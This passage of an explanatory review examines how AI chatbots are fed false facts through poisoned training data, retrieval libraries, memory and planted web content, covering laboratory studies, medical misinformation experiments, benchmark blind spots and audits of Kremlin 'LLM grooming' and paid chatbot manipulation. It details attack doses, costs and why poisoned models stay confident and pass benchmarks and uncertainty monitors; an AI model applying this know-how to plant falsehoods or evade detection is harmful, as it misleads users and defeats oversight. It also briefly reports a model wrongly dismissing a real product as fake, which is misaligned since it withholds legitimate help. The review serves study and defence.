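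Suspicion can also lead a model to reject real products. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents. In 8 of 10 cases without any attack, it dismissed the program or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini gave sensible answers to the same requests, but after the researchers planted evidence for add-ons that didn't exist, it recommended them in all 10 cases. When invented sources cited one another, 15 percent of the answers that didn't endorse the product still shifted noticeably in its favour.

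### Whether this counts as data poisoning

None of this is data poisoning on the strict reading that NIST's terms suggest, because nobody trains a model on the false material. Zou and colleagues put "poisoned" in the name of their attack, but they say plainly that it doesn't poison any model's training data, and they call it knowledge corruption. Wang and colleagues describe tool poisoning as a specialised form of prompt injection. So does Willison, who says the problem arises because models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

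The case for the narrow use of "data poisoning" is mostly practical. An organisation can remove a false document from a retrieval library in minutes and see from its records which answers relied on it. False training data may be impossible to find, and undoing its effect can require more training. Using the same term for both also encourages people to compare numbers that mean different things. Five texts in a retrieval library and 250 documents in a pretraining set both sound alarmingly small, but the first number depends on what a search program selects and the second on how a model learns.

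Supporters of a broader use of the term can point to older security terms. Long before chatbots existed, engineers spoke of poisoning the caches that match website names to addresses, which involved no machine learning. Microsoft likens the memory prompts to "SEO poisoning", the manipulation of search rankings. It also notes that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, already lists memory poisoning as a technique. The organisation that runs a chatbot is responsible for the whole system, including its library and memory, so a definition that covers only the model's weights could leave those parts unchecked.

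Long-term memory is the hardest case for the narrow view that data poisoning means only tampering with training. An assistant can read something once and still answer differently months later, after the source has gone. The user can hardly distinguish this from learning, even though the weights have not changed. But the user can open the list of memories and delete the entry, while nobody can do the same to a fact spread across billions of weights. That is a good reason to keep "data poisoning" for training and to call the other cases retrieval poisoning and memory poisoning.

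Libicki's older term, "semantic attack", avoids the dispute because it applies whether or not anyone has trained a model. "Tool poisoning" is less helpful because most researchers use it for instructions hidden in tool descriptions. "False tool result" is an adequate name for the wrong exchange rate in the school budget, which isn't prompt injection because it contains no instruction, and isn't data poisoning in the narrow sense because it changes no weights.

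## Why a poisoned model stays fluent while its conclusions change

When a tool gives a model a false exchange rate, the model's weights don't change, so its prose should stay fluent. Poisoned training text does change the weights, and the same weights produce both the model's grammar and its facts. The model usually stays fluent anyway, because a false sentence can teach grammar just as well as a true one.

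### What training rewards

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to reduce −log p(token) for each next token in the text. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Berlin" share their first five tokens, so they train the model identically on those tokens. At the sixth, training raises the probability of whichever city appears, whether or not it is correct, because the loss is calculated from the text alone.

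The pressure to change also tends to be greatest at the false word. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The pressure to raise the score of the token that actually came next is

1 − p(token).

If the model already gave "is" a probability of 0.99 and "Berlin" a probability of 0.05, the training pressure to raise them is 0.01 for "is" and 0.95 for "Berlin". A well-written falsehood therefore changes what the model states as fact much more than its grammar, which was already right. This is a simplification, because the model uses the same weights for many sentences and a change made for one can disturb others.

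True statements might still have an advantage if they fit together better than false ones. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models (3.5 to 86 million parameters) on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only copied the frequencies in its text would split its probability evenly between the two. When the errors were random, the largest model gave the correct solution 59.0 percent of the probability, and the smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct solution got 43.5 to 48.8 percent across all model sizes. About half of the shortfall from 50 percent disappeared when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length.

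A model cannot predict a random error from the problem, but it can learn a consistent false rule much as it learns the true one. An attacker who repeats the same falsehood everywhere supplies a consistent error. Not all consistent errors did equally well. In another experiment, the correct answer scored 55.6 percent against a single false rule that altered only the first step of a calculation. Krestnikov had suspected that models favour answers that are easier to compress, but two experiments designed to show this did not.

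The same work shows that tests comparing the truth with one false answer can overstate a model's accuracy. Suppose half of a model's training text is correct and the other half contains ten different errors in equal numbers. A model that copies those frequencies gives the truth a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05, so the truth scores higher in every comparison even though the model is wrong half the time. Krestnikov's largest model scored the correct solution higher in 87.4 percent of such pairs, compared with 59.0 percent against all the possible errors together.

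### A preference that changes sign

Researchers often measure a planted falsehood with the log-likelihood difference,

D = log p(correct | prompt) − log p(false | prompt).

A positive D means the model prefers the correct answer, and a negative D means it prefers the false one. As a made-up example, suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 and "Berlin" 0.05, with the remaining 0.15 spread over other words. Using natural logarithms,

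D = log(0.80 ÷ 0.05) = log 16 ≈ +2.77.

If poisoning swaps the two probabilities,

D = log(0.05 ÷ 0.80) ≈ −2.77.

The model still puts 0.80 on its top answer and 0.15 on answers other than Paris and Berlin. It is exactly as confident as before, so a monitor that checks for uncertainty would not detect the change. If poisoning had instead left the model with 0.45 on Paris and 0.40 on Berlin, D would be only about +0.12, and the probabilities would show the uncertainty.

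D depends only on the two answers being compared, as does Tian and Rizoiu's measure r. But D sums the log probabilities of an answer's tokens, while r averages them, so longer answers tend to score lower under D.

### Overwriting facts during an update

*Layer of Truth* used D to follow models through continual pretraining. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, at the National University of Singapore, further trained four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements of 52 facts. The statements were written like news reports, encyclopedia entries, forum posts, academic papers or social media captions. Each fact had a plausible false version, such as Marseille as the capital of France or 78 as the atomic number of gold. The researchers varied the share of false statements and sorted the models' answers into correct, poisoned and ambiguous.

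| False share of statements | Answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model |

Ambiguous answers mostly stayed between 25 and 35 percent, so false answers largely replaced correct ones, as in the example where the two probabilities swap. (The abstract gives the figure of over 55 percent for false shares from 50 percent up, which does not match the results for 50 percent.)

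These rates are close to what simple counting would predict. At a false share of 10 percent, the model with 3 billion parameters gave 8 percent false answers and 64 percent correct ones. Leaving out the ambiguous answers,

8 ÷ (8 + 64) ≈ 11 percent.

At 50 percent, roughly 30 percent of answers were false and 30 percent were ambiguous, so the same calculation gives about 43 percent. This fits the argument that a false belief depends on its share of the statements about the subject. However, the training text contained only statements of these facts, so the share of statements about the subject that were false was also the false share of the whole text. Adding false statements also meant removing true ones. The experiment therefore can't show how the models would have behaved if the same falsehoods had made up a small part of an ordinary update.

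Models often kept preferring the correct answer through a long stretch of training, then switched to a wrong one within a short stretch. Familiar, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which is a little surprising because the original pretraining text presumably contained more true statements about the familiar ones.

Churina and colleagues then looked for where in the model the false answer emerged. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers (36 in the 3-billion-parameter model), and each layer modifies a set of internal numbers. The researchers applied the model's final output step to the numbers after each layer to get a rough estimate of which answer was ahead at that point. When at least half the statements were false, the preference for false answers appeared mainly from layer 25 onwards. In one poisoned model, "cheetah" stayed ahead of "tiger" as the fastest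 animal for the first 26 or so layers, then fell far behind.

This is only weak evidence that the poisoned model still encodes the correct answer and loses it in the late layers. When only 10 percent of the statements were false, the preference for correct answers was also strongest in the late layers, so these may simply be where any answer becomes readable. Results also varied widely between questions, and one model switched from "zebra" to "okapi" as early as layer 9.

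The team also copied internal numbers from a clean model into a poisoned one at a single layer and let the remaining layers run. This restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8 percent of cases, again mostly in late layers. It worked less well when the poisoned model strongly preferred the falsehood. Copying numbers from the last few layers is close to copying the clean model's answer, so it reveals little about where the fact is stored. It is also not a practical repair, since anyone who has the clean model could use that instead.

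At first, the poisoned models generated fluent justifications for their new answers. One output stated that helium has atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus", which is sound reasoning from a false premise (helium has two). Later in training the prose broke down. One model still named Marseille as the capital of France, but its output continued with a request for restaurant tips in the style of a travel forum instead of an explanation. Others repeated one phrase over and over. This breakdown is an important exception to the idea that fluency survives, and it probably reflects the narrow training text, which repeated a few facts in a few styles.

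Some answers were also malformed when the question required a set format, such as a single word or structured data. But the example in *Layer of Truth* shows that the model had trouble with formats before any poisoning. It returned "The answer is 42" when it was asked for structured output naming the object that hockey players hit.

The results on general tests were hard to interpret. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the poisoned models with 3 billion parameters lost 12 to 16 percentage points on average. Churina and colleagues attribute this to the false data, but a control trained only on true statements lost 15 to 17 points. Poisoned models with 7 billion parameters lost more, which may be a real effect of the poison, but the control was a smaller model. On TruthfulQA, which is meant to test truthfulness, the poisoned 3-billion-parameter models stayed within about 1.3 points of the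 original, even when they got most of the 52 facts wrong.

### Medical misinformation and unchanged test scores

The best-known test of this kind of poisoning concerns medicine, as does Libicki's example of the health server. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University planted misinformation in The Pile, a large public collection of training text, and trained models on the result. According to TechSpot, they used GPT-3.5 to write false articles on 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They first replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the relevant text in one of the three fields, then tried much smaller shares.

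In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, Tangermann quotes the paper's figures for the smallest dose. Replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8 percent, and the 2,000 articles used cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that over 7 percent of answers at this dose contained incorrect information. The first percentage is an increase and the second is a share of all answers, so they don't contradict each other but can't be combined.

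Harm in a free-form medical answer is harder to score than a choice between Paris and Berlin. Tian and Rizoiu note that the team used blinded clinical review, in which reviewers judged passages without knowing which model had written them. This guards against bias from reviewers who expect a poisoned model to be dangerous.

The 0.001 percent dose was still one million tokens on vaccines, which is a lot of text about one subject. Zhang and colleagues used about as much for each of their comparisons between products or facts, though their overall share of poisoned text was a hundred times higher. The NYU team also estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text, would take 40,000 articles and less than $100. That is the original attack multiplied by 20, which assumes that the effect depends on the share of poisoned text. The team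 did not train a model that large to check.

On five medical benchmarks, the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones. TechSpot reports that prompt engineering and instruction tuning failed to undo the damage. At the higher doses, according to TechSpot, the models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the attack had not targeted, an increase the benchmarks also did not detect.

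Earlier work changed a model's medical facts without harming its fluency by editing its weights directly, as Mithril Security did with the moon landing. *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (2023) describes editing four models to make false claims, such as that aspirin treats cancer. The largest had about 6 billion parameters, and its perplexity on medical text was 7.82 both before and after the edits. The later journal version, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, covers 1,025 false facts and reports that performance on other biomedical tasks held up.

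The same problem can occur in a large commercial model. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical examples scored close to clean versions on three standard sets of medical questions.

### Why a benchmark can miss a false fact

The simplest reason is that a benchmark may ask almost nothing about the altered fact. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body instead of the left. Afterwards it favoured the false location on all 12 direct probes. They then gave it MMLU, the broad test of 14,042 questions they had also used for the false capitals. Only six questions mention the spleen, and only two ask where it is. Even if the model had got both wrong because of the poison, its score would have fallen by

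2 ÷ 14,042 ≈ 0.014 percent.

In fact, the model got both right. Its answers followed the planted claim on one set of questions about the spleen but not on another, so even a benchmark with better coverage might have missed the claim.

The overall score fell by 8.0 percentage points, only 0.2 points more than the matched control's. As with the false capitals, extra training explained nearly all of the drop.

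Comparing a poisoned model only with the original can hide harm as well as exaggerate it. When Tian and Rizoiu put five worked examples before each MMLU question, the model trained on a false capital scored 72.08 percent and the original scored 72.07. A control model given the same training on true statements scored 73.24, which was 1.16 points higher than the poisoned model. But repeating the training with different random seeds changed the comparison greatly. In one pair, scored without the worked examples, the poisoned model came out 10.4 points ahead because the control had done badly. These differences vary too much between training runs to reliably show that a model was trained on one false capital.

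The NYU team's defence avoids the problem by checking the model's output against an independent source of facts. Their program picks out medical terms in an answer and looks up the relations between them in a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established links such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, reports that it caught 91.9 percent of harmful content in near-real time, on ordinary consumer hardware, and that it works with any model. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, give its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught (recall) with the share of alarms that were correct (precision):

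F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 85.7 percent.

With recall at 91.9 percent, precision must have been about 80 percent, so roughly one alarm in five was false. False alarms would make up a larger share of the total in ordinary use, where harmful statements are presumably rarer than in the test. The method also requires the relevant fact to be in the database. That requirement is reasonable for established drugs, less so for new research, and impossible to meet for a slanted opinion about a politician.

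### From a false answer to a wrong decision

A direct probe tests the altered fact, so it avoids the coverage problem, but it can still mislead someone who wants to know what the model will do with the fact. Tian and Rizoiu measured the difference with a card-picking game called Guess the Capital. A board shows eight cities, including a country's true capital and the planted false one. The model can't see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital is in a given group of four of the cities, and a rule then picks the city that best fits the answers. Because the rule is fixed and the model was never trained on the game, a different pick must come from different answers.

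Four of the seven questions put the true and false capitals on opposite sides. The false capital can beat the true one only if at least three of those four answers favour it, or two with the help of a tie-break. If each answer favours it with probability q, and the answers are independent, the chance of getting at least three is

4q³(1 − q) + q⁴.

After poisoning, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, favoured the false side on 42.4 percent of such questions, compared with about 28 percent for clean versions. The formula gives 21 percent for poisoned models and 7 percent for clean ones. In the actual games, the rule picked the false capital 21.3 percent and 6.9 percent of the time, respectively. The close match may be partly luck, since the formula ignores ties and the other six cities.

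The same poisoned model had preferred the false capital on every direct probe, and it still chose that capital 94.5 percent of the time when picking from eight names. The biggest drop therefore came between naming a capital and answering a yes-or-no question about it, before the rule had any effect. Completing "The capital of France is" and judging whether the capital of France is one of four cities seem to be partly separate skills, and the false sentences mainly trained the first.

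The table gives results for all eight models, each after 1,000 false statements per country or 1,000 true ones.

| Model | False capital picked: clean → poisoned | Correct capital picked: clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
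| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

Gemma-2-9B lost 26.4 points of accuracy, but selections of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points, so most of its extra mistakes were other cities. If a model answers some questions as if the capital were Paris and others as if it were Berlin, the rule can select Madrid. An investigator who looked only for the attacker's answer would miss these errors.

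A model can also pass the direct probe and still make worse decisions. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models kept preferring the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games that changed from the true capital to the false one. Even in the cases that passed, the preference for the true capital had almost disappeared. The average log-likelihood difference per token fell from +18.4 to +0.15 in those cases, compared with a fall from +16.4 to −0.30 in the cases that failed. A pass-or-fail test separates the two groups by whether the difference is above or below zero, although it fell by almost the same amount in both.

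At the higher dose, false statements made up about 35 percent of the two smallest models' training text and outnumbered true statements about the same countries by roughly two to one. An attacker could hardly reach those levels in an ordinary pretraining run, but the results show how a false fact can affect a model's decisions once the model has learned it thoroughly.

### A story without its number

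The Facebook posts about Australia's bushfires inflated the number of people accused of lighting fires from 24 to more than 180 and misreported charges as arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu used 100 passages from the posts, 1.76 percent of the training text, and asked the trained models for summaries, opinions and public briefings. Models trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 for the neutral control and 3 of 36 for a second control trained on corrected versions of the posts.

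Thirteen of the 15 assertions appeared in answers to questions that never mentioned arson. The claim appeared most often in response to requests for a public briefing, in seven of nine answers. Only seven of the 15 assertions gave the false number, 183. Others reported 13 or 133 arrests, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the assertions.

Tian and Rizoiu tested which part of the posts the model learned the claim from by writing new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately.

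| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 | Charged over alleged fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The model learned the story from the wording, even when the correct number appeared beside it. Twelve answers per row is a small sample, but the pattern for wording held in a second set of 36 answers per row, which had 14 and 16 assertions after the arrest wording and none otherwise. The number had a weaker effect in this set, at 4 answers in 36. People also tend to remember the gist of a story after forgetting its details, but this similarity doesn't show that models and people forget for the same reason.

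A poisoned model can keep reaching wrong conclusions after it has mostly stopped repeating the planted number. Partway through training on the original posts, the models gave the planted number, 183, in 22 of 48 replies about how many people had been charged. By the end they gave it in only 3, and most of the earlier replies of 183 had become 133. Tian and Rizoiu also checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure of 24 exceeds neither, and the number of wrong outcomes rose over the same period from 78 to 86 of 96. Poisoning was not the only cause, because models trained on neutral text also drifted towards 133 and ended with 68 wrong outcomes. Models trained on corrected posts ended with 48.

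The models in this experiment wrote poorly and were unreliable. One neutral model repeated the same sentence about fires in the north-west of the state, and models trained on corrected posts often gave the wrong number of charges. The paper's main text identifies the model as Qwen3.5, but the appendix specifies Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Correcting the fact

Further training on unrelated text doesn't seem to be enough to correct a poisoned model. In one experiment with false capitals, Tian and Rizoiu gave the poisoned models 2,048 more updates on text that left out the affected countries, and the number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 of 165. Training on true statements about the countries, the obvious remedy, restored the direct answers, but in one experiment it ruined the game.

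In that experiment, false statements replaced the true ones in the training text of Qwen2.5-1.5B. After 2,048 corrective updates, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 percent of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game averaged 10.8 percent, below the 12.5 percent expected from random picks. Clean models given the same correction scored 88.4 percent in the game.

The collapse came with the corrective training, though only in models that had been poisoned. Before the correction, those models had scored between 81.1 and 93.5 percent in the game. Afterward, they answered "true" to the yes-or-no questions about half the time, whether or not it was the right answer. They had not gone back to the false capitals, which the rule picked on just 25 of 825 boards. Tian and Rizoiu don't identify the mechanism.

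When they instead added the false statements beside the true ones, nothing similar happened. Correction brought accuracy on direct answers back to 98.8 percent, while game accuracy went from 88.8 to 82.7 percent, so the models kept most of it throughout. Some clean models in this version also did poorly after further training, so the remaining loss is hard to attribute to the poison. But the poisoned models preferred the truth by a smaller margin, with a median log-likelihood difference per token of around 5, compared with 13 to 17 in corrected clean models.

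The collapse is striking, but the test was narrow. Tian and Rizoiu had planned to try three models on three types of fact, but in six of the nine combinations the clean models weren't good enough at the game to continue. Among the other three, the clean models stayed competent throughout only for Qwen2.5-1.5B with capitals. The result shows that a developer can repair the answer to a direct question and break something else, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

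### Whether the findings hold for larger models

Most of these experiments used models that are very small by current standards. *Layer of Truth* tested models with up to 7 billion parameters. The largest model in the capital game has 48 billion but uses only 3 billion at a time, and the detailed bushfire and correction results come from models with 1.5 billion. Size didn't have a consistent effect within this range. Among the Qwen2.5 models, picks of the false capital rose by 14.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters and by 3.1 points at 3 billion, but Gemma-2-9B was more affected than several smaller models.

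Benchmarks probably have the same weakness with larger models, since a test with two questions about the spleen covers the topic equally thinly whatever the model's size. The results with GPT-4o also suggest this. It is much less clear whether larger models would show the same gap between direct answers and decisions. A better model might connect its facts more reliably, which could help it detect a contradiction but could also spread the falsehood further.

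One of Tian and Rizoiu's smaller tests suggests how. They asked poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B for the currency or continent of a country's capital. Asked only for the currency for France, one model correctly answered the euro, but when it had to name the capital first, it wrote London and then the pound sterling. Across 231 questions, the models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they didn't. Only four of the questions, all put to the same model, met the researchers' strictest checks. But a false fact that stays out of a short answer could still enter a reasoning model's intermediate steps.

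## What has been found outside the laboratory

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that a deployed frontier model (one of the most capable available) holds a false belief because someone deliberately poisoned its training data. People do publish false material for chatbots to pick up, and chatbots have repeated some of it. But someone who gets a false answer from a commercial chatbot can't tell from the answer alone where it came from. Researchers can tell in a laboratory because they planted the false text themselves and can compare the model with one that never saw it.

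### Tracing a false answer to its cause

A chatbot could give the same wrong answer for different reasons. If it names Berlin as the capital of France, the model may have learned this in training, the application may have retrieved a page that says so, or the model may have made a mistake.

An investigator can narrow down the source of a false answer by turning off web search and asking again several times, because answers vary. If the false answer goes away, it probably came from search. If it stays, either training or an ordinary error could explain it. Dates also help, because a model can't have learned from a page that appeared after its developer finished collecting training data. A falsehood that a chatbot repeats within hours of publication almost certainly reached it through search.

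The links in a chatbot's answer are limited evidence of where the answer came from. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their own answers. In the tests for Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, one of which produced no citations, so an answer without a link may still have come from a web page.

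To show that someone deliberately poisoned a model's training data, an investigator would need evidence that they published a text in order to influence a model, and that the developer trained on it. The model would also have to repeat the text's claim with search turned off, while a comparable model trained without the text did not. Outsiders can rarely get all of this evidence for a commercial model, because the leading companies keep their training data private and training a second model without the text would be very expensive. An open model such as Olmo 3, whose training data is public, would be much easier to investigate.

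### The Pravda network and NewsGuard's audit

Pravda is a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. It only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the sites seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers.

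Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". The term covers flooding the web with false claims in the hope that they will enter training data or that chatbots will find them through search. Only the first is data poisoning in the narrow sense, and much of the dispute about Pravda comes from treating the two as the same.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the best-known audit in March 2025. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. They also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned propagandist, who had told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His statement is good evidence that at least one propagandist had this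 aim, but it doesn't show that anyone achieved it.

The chatbots answered questions about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gives the full breakdown: 33.5 percent of answers repeated the story, 48.2 percent debunked it and 18.2 percent were inconclusive. The online journal Riddle puts the total at 450 answers, of which 56 linked to a Pravda site. About 151 answers were therefore false, and even if all 56 links appeared in false answers,

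151 − 56 = 95

false answers contained no link to the network. The true number is higher, because some of the answers that debunked a story also cited the sites. NewsGuard attributed all the false answers to Pravda because Pravda had spread the stories. But a network that copies its material from elsewhere is rarely the only place to find it, and the chatbots could have picked up the same stories from the original sources.

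NewsGuard also says in its summary that 3.6 million Pravda articles from 2024 "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". The network published that many articles, but NewsGuard did not measure how many of them any chatbot had used, in training or otherwise. The summary also refers to "retrieved data" and search results, so the false answers may not have come from training.

### The case for data voids

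In a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov and colleagues, most of them at the universities of Manchester and Bern, criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and its scoring rules, and for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. They also accused NewsGuard of counting claims as repeated when the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation. NewsGuard's breakdown does list debunked stories separately, so this accusation is hard to judge without the scoring rules.

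On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using the ordinary web versions. They ran four separate sessions with each chatbot in each of two cities, which gave

4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 sessions × 13 questions = 416 answers.

Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8 percent, linked to a Pravda site. Whether an answer included such a link depended heavily on the question.

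| Questions | Example | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 taken from NewsGuard | Did Zelensky ban the social network Truth Social? | 160 | 14 |
| 3 on widely debunked claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| 5 on details found only in Pravda stories | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia? | 160 | 20 |

Four of the 34 answers used the link to support a false claim. Only one of the other 30 explicitly labelled the Pravda site a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as one of several conflicting reports, which could leave a reader thinking the matter was unresolved.

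Alyukov and colleagues attribute the pattern to "data voids", a term from earlier research on search engines. When reputable outlets have written nothing about a subject, a search returns whatever else is available. A chatbot asked about 13 laboratories in Armenia finds Pravda because hardly anyone else has mentioned them. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced links in answers to every kind of question, including questions about widely debunked claims.

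This explains the links convincingly but is a weaker argument against manipulation. Poisoned training text should also work best on obscure subjects, and a propagandist can fill a void on purpose. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research in which hostile states may have been doing this. Alyukov and colleagues accept the possibility but think it unlikely here, since Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Bulk publishing would still fill many voids, even if nobody targeted them.

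Data voids filled by Pravda also don't explain most of the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, or 13.5 percent of its own 104 answers, and it never linked to a Pravda site. The researchers doubt that these were ordinary errors, because several chatbots gave the same false answer to the same question. But every question asked for a yes or a no, so two chatbots could agree just by both wrongly saying yes. Gemini's answers to a repeated question also differed 17 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 4 percent for the other chatbots, which looks more like guessing than a firmly learned falsehood.

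Nobody has fully explained why one audit found 33 percent and the other 5 percent. The chatbots, wording and scoring all differed, and companies may have changed their products in the weeks between the audits. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories, but two stories are too few to support a conclusion.

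### Audits from 2026

In July 2026, the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group, as Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. The claims were lurid, and one was that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. The models endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate in 16.6 percent of answers. Another 30.9 percent discussed the subject without warning the user about the source, and 52 percent rejected the claims in some way.

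InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that Demos examined a sample of 3,000 answers and called the tactic "RAG poisoning", meaning retrieval poisoning through respectable-looking sites. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral objected that Demos had tested a raw model rather than a finished product. Both points limit how far the audit's findings apply to the chatbots most people use.

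The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that rates websites for disinformation risk, looked for data voids. In an October audit, it asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of these answers and Mistral in 71 percent.

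"Repeated" is a broad category here. Asked whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye in Ukraine, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. That counts as repeating it. Mistral once answered with a plain yes, but it got the same question eight times and its replies ranged from that to saying there was no evidence. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 percent and Mistral in 48 percent. As shares of all the answers about such claims, this comes to

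Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20 percent,

Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34 percent.

The organisation then blocked 191 suspect sites from Claude's searches, which the other audits had not done. Those sites had appeared in 30 of 34 matched answers, and with the block they appeared in one. Yet about as many answers agreed with the false claim either way (10 and 13 of the 34), though the sample is small. Other sites may have carried the same claims, or the question itself may have suggested the answer.

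The largest audit, however, found that chatbots rarely agreed with Kremlin propaganda. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026), both at Princeton, describe a system that wrote 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and scored nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 percent of the answers agreed with a propaganda narrative, even when the question was based on that narrative, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models gave the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time. Some models still cited Pravda sites, but they cited reliable news outlets far more often.

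| Audit | Where the questions came from | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Demos | Lurid claims from one sanctioned organisation | 16.6% endorsed a claim or treated it as legitimate |
| Global Disinformation Index | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70–71% repeated a claim, in many cases with a caveat |
| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda and ordinary news | Under 10% agreed with a propaganda narrative |

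The spread from under 10 to over 70 percent is probably due more to the choice of questions and the scoring than to the models. A model is fairly likely to give the Russian version when asked about an obscure village that only Russian state media have written about, but not when asked an ordinary question about the war. We can't tell from any of these percentages whether a false answer came from training or from search.

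### Paid recommendations

Companies manipulate chatbots too. Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, is the business of getting a client's material into AI chatbots' answers, much as search engine optimisation gets it into search results. It includes both ordinary marketing and fraud.

The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV staged a demonstration for its consumer rights programme on 15 March 2026. China Media Project (2026), a research group that follows Chinese media, describes how an industry insider made up a smartwatch called the Apollo-9, with "black hole-level battery life", and used software sold openly online to spread fake reviews of it. Within hours, a popular chatbot was recommending the watch, and three days later several chatbots were.

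This is one of the few cases in which the cause is clear: the chatbots almost certainly found the reviews through search. The watch did not exist, so no earlier training text could have described it, and several chatbots are very unlikely to have invented the same product by chance. A few hours is also far too short for a developer to collect the reviews, train a model on them and release it. However, CCTV was making a television programme, not running an experiment, and the demonstration gives no success rate.

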